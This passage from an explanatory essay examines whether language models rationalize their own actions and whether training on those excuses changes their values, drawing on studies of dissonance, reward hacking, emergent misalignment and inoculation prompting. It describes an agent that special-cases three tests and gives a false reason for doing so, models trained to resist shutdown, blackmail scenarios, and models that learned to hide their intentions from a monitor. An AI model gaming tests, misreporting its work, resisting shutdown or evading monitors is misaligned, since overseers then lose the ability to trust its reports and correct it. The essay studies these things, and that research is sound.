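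This is a better comparison with human leniency than the mathematics example, because the model had the same task both times. Unlike the people in Trouche and colleagues' experiment, the model also had no rival answer to defend. The cause is still unclear, but the models may be continuing a pattern in human writing, since people who have just handed in work rarely call it dangerous or wrong.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's hints fit this pattern. The most effective kind presented the answer as one the model had already given, followed by a request to explain it. This resembles the trick Johansson and Hall played on people with swapped photographs. Like those people, the models often gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

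People in the photograph experiment were also more likely to choose the same face later, but the models' ratings depend on the conversation. When Khullar and colleagues moved a model's code to a fresh conversation, the model no longer favoured it. The model's judgement was slanted only while its earlier response was in the conversation, and its underlying standards had not changed.

### Essays for and against Putin

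The study that comes closest to claiming a changed preference is *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), a version of the classic dissonance experiment. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against the Russian leader Vladimir Putin, or about a statistical topic. They then asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, and told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. One of the researchers was Eddie Harmon-Jones, who proposed the action-based model of dissonance.

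In the first experiment, with 150 essays, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved strongly towards the view in the essay it had just written. A second experiment, with 900 essays, tested whether this effect depended on choice. In half the conversations, Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it was free to choose but that one kind would be more useful to them, as psychologists usually tell human participants. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write the favourable essay than after choosing the hostile one.

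The ratings shifted in both halves, but more when GPT-4o had nominally chosen. Each half had its own control essays, so it is fairest to measure the shifts against those. After a favourable essay, ratings were 1.24 standard deviations above the control with a choice and 0.95 above it without one. After a hostile essay, they were 1.09 below with a choice and 0.81 below without. Choice made the shift about a third larger in each direction. Lehr and colleagues had another model rate the essays for quality and favourability, and found that differences between the essays didn't explain the larger shift.

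In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey disagreed with the interpretation. They repeated the first experiment three times, and in some conversations the user, rather than GPT-4o, supplied the essay. The ratings still moved towards the essay's position. A model predicts each word from all the text before it, so a page of praise for Putin can make further praise more likely, whoever wrote it.

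This is a strong objection to the first experiment, but Lehr and colleagues had anticipated it and ran the second experiment for that reason. Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between free and forced essays. They argue instead that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and that an offer of choice is one such change. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues offered new data against the criticism and wrote that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. A good test would word both the offers of choice and the commands in many different ways. If the offers consistently produced larger shifts, chance differences in wording would be an unlikely explanation.

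Even then, GPT-4o would resemble the people in psychology textbooks more than those in Vaidis and colleagues' large replication, where freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. GPT-4o's training text probably includes many descriptions of dissonance experiments, most by writers who assumed the effect of choice was real. The model may have learned from these how a person in such an experiment is supposed to behave.

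*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulations in which language models played the participants in attitude experiments. Some simulated participants followed decision rules based on Festinger's theory, Bem's theory or a related one. A minimal version without these rules showed no change of attitude in any condition. So whether a model's stated opinions shift depends a good deal on how researchers set up the task.

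Neither GPT-4o experiment shows a lasting change. Writing an essay doesn't alter the model's weights, and a new conversation normally begins without the essay. A student who talks herself into supporting higher fees may still support them a week later, but GPT-4o's change would last only if something carried the essay forward, such as a stored memory or further training on it.

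## Whether justification would change an AI agent's values

An essay like GPT-4o's could affect later models, because developers often train models on text that models have written. STaR, for example, trains a model on reasons the model produced. So an agent that finds reasons for something it has done might pursue different goals after further training. This would be value revision, a lasting change in an agent's goals caused by reasons made to fit its own behaviour.

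The reasons an agent writes to justify its actions change its values only if they influence its later choices. That influence must last, whether through further training, a stored memory or text that trains a successor. The reasons must also change the agent's goals, not only its beliefs about the facts.

A new goal is hard to tell from a new belief. Suppose an agent skips a slow safety check and says the check repeats an earlier one. If it keeps skipping the check because it believes this, it should start running the check again when someone shows it that the two differ. If it has come to care more about finishing quickly, it will find another reason to skip the check, as Dana would find another reason if the newspaper seller proved that his papers had been dry.

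### An agent that explains a shortcut

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program that calculates delivery dates, and uses three automated tests to check the fix. The agent can't find the bug, so it adds code that gives the right answer for the three dates in the tests and leaves the rest of the program broken. In its report, it writes that customers need a release today and that a quick fix serves them better than a thorough one. It actually took the shortcut because earlier training had rewarded it for passing tests, and this was the easiest way to pass.

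The company then trains the next version on transcripts of successful work, including this one. The new version is slightly more likely to write that quick fixes serve customers better. When someone asks it to check a contract, it writes this first, then reads only the first page and reports no problems. The excuse that the earlier version wrote after taking a shortcut has become the new version's reason for taking one. If the company trains on that transcript too, a habit of passing tests may grow into a preference for speed over care.

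Several things could break this loop. Better tests would keep the shortcut out of the training data. The company could delete the explanation and train only on the repair, although the model might still learn the shortcut. The explanation might be too specific to affect other work, since "the firm uses only these three dates" has no bearing on contracts. The next version might repeat the explanation without acting on it, or later training on careful work might remove the tendency.

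Whether the habit grows depends on all of these factors together. Suppose the agent takes 100 shortcuts, the tests catch 40% of them, half of the explanations for the rest are general enough to apply elsewhere, and each of those leads to three shortcuts in the next round. The next round then has 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 3 = 90 new shortcuts, the one after has 81, and the habit slowly fades. If the tests catch only 20%, those two rounds have 120 and 144, and the habit grows.

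### Does training on reasons change behaviour?

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether training on a model's reasoning can pass on a habit that its answers don't show. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by cheating. They prompted the model to pass the tests anyway, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then discarded every solution that cheated, removed the prompt, and trained the model on the honest solutions and the reasoning that led to them.

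On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more than it had before training. Training on the same honest solutions with the prompt left in place made it cheat less. The likely cause is the reasoning in the solutions, 32% of which stated an intention to pass the tests. In one example, the model considered adding special cases for the incorrect tests before deciding to write the program properly. The training examples contained no cheating, but their reasoning often mentioned the tests, and a model tends to give answers that fit what it has just written.

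Azarbal and colleagues used only 146 examples and did not train a copy on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have shown how much the reasoning contributed. The result also depended on the model. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after this training, but still more than after ordinary training on honest solutions.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when training examples included good reasons for the assistant's behavior. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to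 about 3%. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, so the difference came from how it explained itself or from something else about the responses in the second set.

Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text by training on conversations in which the user faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The model applied something it learned from giving advice to its own conduct, which is some evidence that the training affected its goals. Kutasov and colleagues also taught the model values through documents and stories, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. But the reasons in the training text came from a model instructed to follow a written statement of values, and they were real grounds for behaving well rather than excuses made up for an act.

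De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a much simpler habit, putting the final answer in a box. A small model that learned this from maths problems boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. The figure rose to 94.5% when each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer. But an irrelevant sentence, which said only that the question came from a larger set, also raised the figure from 10.3% to 62.5%, and they could not explain why. Some of the apparent influence of reasons may therefore come from training on any fixed sentence.

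The same researchers trained another small model to argue that its continued operation was worth preserving. Training examples with the most explicit first-person reasons produced the strongest resistance to shutdown in new situations. This resistance comes closer to a change of goals than boxing answers does. The researchers also found that further training on ordinary, harmless examples erased the values another team had taught a larger model, but left its general abilities intact.

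An agent that rationalizes produces its own reasons, so it matters whether a model learns more from its own statements than from someone else's. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to events such as a late bus, written as if by someone with a particular belief about himself. Models trained on the reactions of a person who thought he was incapable later answered "I don't know" to factual questions they had got right before, about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The trained belief itself remained when Wu and colleagues gave the models another role to play.

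In one model, when the training sentences were the model's own replies, the trained belief spread by 22.0 percentage points to kinds of response that the training had not covered. The spread was 16.5 points when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of a man called Sam, and 13.8 when they appeared as entries in the model's own diary-like record, so writing in the first person didn't add to the effect. The larger effect of replies would matter for an agent that trains on its own excuses. However, the trained belief was about the self, and the sentences did not justify anything the model had done.

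The reasons a model gives can also have no effect on its behavior. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, trained openly available models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. A reader then deleted the reasoning from one of these models' responses and let the model continue from there. It still cheated in all 20 attempts. Training such a model on different reasons might change the reasons it writes without affecting its cheating.

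### What models can report about their habits

The agent with the delivery program might break the loop by explaining itself accurately, because "I was rewarded for passing tests" is a poor justification for reading only one page of a contract. Models have some knowledge of this kind. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways without describing the behaviour to them, and the models could then describe it themselves. Some of the models had learned to behave differently when a hidden trigger appeared. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), these models agreed that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on a feature of the user's message.

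This is the closest parallel in language models to the first step of Cushman's theory, in which a habit becomes an explicit belief. It doesn't show the second step, in which the belief improves later planning.

Other research suggests that such knowledge is limited. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to pressure. The correlation between predicted and actual behavior was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact questions, but was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. The models seemed to know how AI assistants tend to behave, but little about themselves in particular. *RL creates split personas* describes a model that sought reward wherever it noticed signs of grading and did not appear to be aware that it did so.

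These findings are compatible if a strong habit trained into a model is distinctive enough for the model to detect, but its ordinary behaviour is not. An agent that rarely takes shortcuts would then have little evidence to draw on when explaining one, and would probably give the explanation an assistant usually gives.

Training models to describe themselves better may also change their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) likewise found that a model's behaviour drifted while it learned to explain itself.

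### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to behave in a certain way can change its character even when the training includes no reasons for the behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Betley's team trained models to write computer code with security flaws and not to mention the flaws. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

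Emergent misalignment from training on flawed code can be understood as inverse planning by the training process. Many kinds of assistant could write flawed code without warning the user, but a malicious one is especially likely to, so training that makes the code more probable also makes malice more probable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with experiments that found a pattern of activity for a malicious character in a model before any of the harmful training. Blocking the pattern during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the model before that training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This suggests that the training brings out a character the model could already play, rather than leading the model to reason its way to new values.

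The size of the effect is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates vary a lot with the judge and the threshold, and that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Golechha and colleagues found the effect only inconsistently in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and much of the increase came from a single test that let the model frame a colleague.

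The new character may also appear only in certain settings. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct passed the usual tests, but still misbehaved when a question contained cues that resembled programming. So a change that seems to have disappeared after further training may still affect a model's answers when a question contains the right cue.

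### Giving the model an outside reason

Betley's team also trained models on the same flawed code but added requests explaining that the code was for teaching. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. In 2025, two groups turned this into a general method called inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training and stop asking afterwards.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included an instruction that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment. The trained models showed far less misalignment when the instruction was removed. With the data on flawed code, an instruction that described the model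 as writing code for users, without mentioning the flaws, did not have this effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to something very like the delivery program. They trained a model on solutions that all cheated by working only for the test the model could see. When they requested such solutions in the training prompt, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than one trained without the request. In most of their experiments, the instructions that best produced the bad behaviour before training also best prevented the model from learning it. But small differences in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

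The company in the example could therefore tell its agent during training that only the three tests matter, even if the program stays broken. The agent would then be following instructions when it took the shortcut, and would have less need to justify the shortcut with a story about what customers want.

Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could return after inoculation when the model was given the original instruction, a harmless prompt of similar form, or even a prompt with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own responses, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly when the network's activity is closer to its activity during the inoculated training.

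Newer versions are meant to contain the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the ordinary instruction with an invented word, but a prompt that mentioned "quarantine" still raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) applies the instruction only to the examples that need it, and finds that more of the unwanted behaviour gets through when some bad examples are missed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small addition to the network.

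It is less clear whether the method works when a model learns from reward. Golechha and colleagues trained one model six times with different instructions about cheating. It learned to cheat every time, and misalignment on two tests was highest in the runs that allowed or requested cheating. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence against the method. Azarbal describes a related reinforcement learning technique called recontextualization. The model generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then is rewarded for them under a prompt that tolerates it. She and her colleagues did the reverse with GPT-4o-mini.

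### How far the twenty-dollar comparison goes

Festinger and Carlsmith paid some students twenty dollars to praise a dull task. The money gave the students a good outside reason to praise it, so they had no need to decide that they had enjoyed it. Similarly, a model that has been asked for flawed code needn't become one that writes it unasked. Tan and colleagues use similar language when they suggest that the instruction works by "explaining away" the bad intent.

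But they also propose a mechanism that doesn't involve a need for justification. Training changes a model more when the model gave the training text a low probability. Suppose a model would write a certain flawed answer with probability 0.01 without an instruction to do so and 0.9 with one, and training continues until the probability is 0.95. Without the instruction, the odds have to rise from 1:99 to 19:1, a factor of almost 1,900. With the instruction, they start at 9:1 and have to slightly more than double.

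An instruction can work without giving the model a reason for the behavior. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" prevented the model from learning to speak Spanish in general, just as an explicit instruction would. Being called Bob doesn't justify speaking Spanish, but it does make Spanish less surprising. The method worked less well with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals. Tan and colleagues also found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated on insecure code. The instruction therefore seems to be partly a cue for the model, unlike a student's twenty dollars, which would not excuse him for telling the truth.

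The students also had a lie of their own to justify, whereas most of the inoculated models learned from examples that someone else had prepared. The human evidence is also less secure than the comparison suggests, since the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues found that students shifted towards the essay's view whether or not they felt free to refuse.

An agent may also supply its own outside reasons. When *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* had language models play the students in the boring-task experiment, the simulated students often treated the task as a form of meditation or a test of concentration. This left them with no dissonance to resolve, and the researchers had to change the instructions to keep the task boring. A developer who adds a reason to the training data therefore can't be sure it is the only one the agent has.

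### Would an agent's present values protect it?

In Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, rather than giving a learner the single goal of getting reward. Over time this builds many separate values, or "shards", each active in the situations that formed it. The agent's present values influence what it does, and so what it gets rewarded for and learns next.

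Training an agent on its own actions could protect its values. An agent that cares about careful work will seldom try a shortcut, so training will seldom have one to reward. If it takes a shortcut once in 10,000 tasks, a training run of 1,000 tasks will probably include none. An agent that takes a shortcut in one task out of ten will be rewarded for about 100. But the same process could also let an agent's habits change its values. When a shortcut is rewarded, training strengthens the thoughts that came before it, which may include an excuse. If the excuse is general, a value that had applied only to programming can start to affect how the agent reads contracts.

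Turner thinks the GPT-4o-mini experiment supports his view, because training on the right answers still strengthened the wrong considerations. A reader objected that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more common, which few people would dispute, but doesn't necessarily strengthen the hidden computation that produced the answer. The experiment tests only whether the written reasoning becomes more common. Another reader thought the interesting question was how much the order of training matters. If reinforcement learning produces much the same values from any starting point, an agent's present values will only delay the change.

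In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a model a set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm, and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model that had never learned the rules. After 120 steps, the two were about equal. The delay was about as long for a model that had learned all the rules except the one about harm, so it didn't come from a specific objection to harm. Including reasons with the rules also made little difference.

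The models kept some of their values, though. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, models with the rules learned to cheat on those tasks but still cheated less on written tasks of a different kind. This fits the idea that values are tied to situations.

The rules also changed how the model explained its harmful answers. In 92% of cases it argued that its rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The model without the rules argued this way in 34% of cases and often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. Howe and Carroll had seen similar excuses when they put the principles in the prompt, but here the model had learned both the rules and the behaviour that broke them.

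Such excuses may make an agent less likely to revise its values. A dieter who decides that desserts at weddings don't count can eat one and keep her rule. Likewise, a model that misdescribes a weapon as small can keep its objection to serious harm. This could be as dangerous as a change of values, because a rule with enough exceptions forbids nothing, but a developer might correct it by teaching the model to judge cases better. Khursheed and colleagues found no easy correction, since reminding the model of its rules did not restore its refusals.

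### Would artificial agents share the human fault?

Byrnes expects that AI agents would rationalize if they planned as he thinks brains do, by holding on to promising thoughts and dropping unpleasant ones. Such an agent would find it unpleasant to imagine how a quick fix might fail, so it would stop thinking once it found an excuse for the fix. It could rationalize without an audience or an evolved wish to look good.

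His argument applies less directly to language models, which learn mostly from predicting text and from rewards at the end of a task. But reinforcement learning strengthens lines of thought that lead to reward. If thinking about a flaw usually makes an agent take longer and fail more tests, training will discourage it from doing so, whether or not anything in the agent resembles displeasure.

One reason to expect artificial agents to differ from people is that they did not evolve among neighbours who judged them, so they have no inherited concern for reputation. But developers who reward a model for winning approval give it a similar incentive, and a model that learns from human writing also learns how people justify their behaviour.

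Unlike evolution, designers can also change the reward deliberately. They can improve the tests, remove bad transcripts or add an inoculating instruction. But they must first notice the problem, and the agent's excuse may prevent that. In the delivery program example, the company put the shortcut into its training data because it looked like success.

The third difference is that developers can check an agent's reasons against its behaviour across thousands of cases during training, which no friend or critic can do for a person. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model states the rule it follows and is then trained until the rule and its behaviour agree. Developers must be careful how they use such checks. Khursheed and colleagues cite research by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions.

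They must also decide whether to correct the explanation or the behaviour, as Cushman's diner must decide whether to change her reasons or her habits. *Self-CTRL* can do either. When it adjusted the behaviour, another model could predict what the first would do 78.5% of the time without seeing the stated rule, up from 73.0%. This is probably because the stated rules were vague and well-meaning, so following them made the first model behave more like a typical good assistant. The agent with the delivery program wrote that quick fixes serve customers better, so the same training would have taught it to make more of them. If it had written that it always does thorough work, the training would have taught it to stop taking shortcuts.
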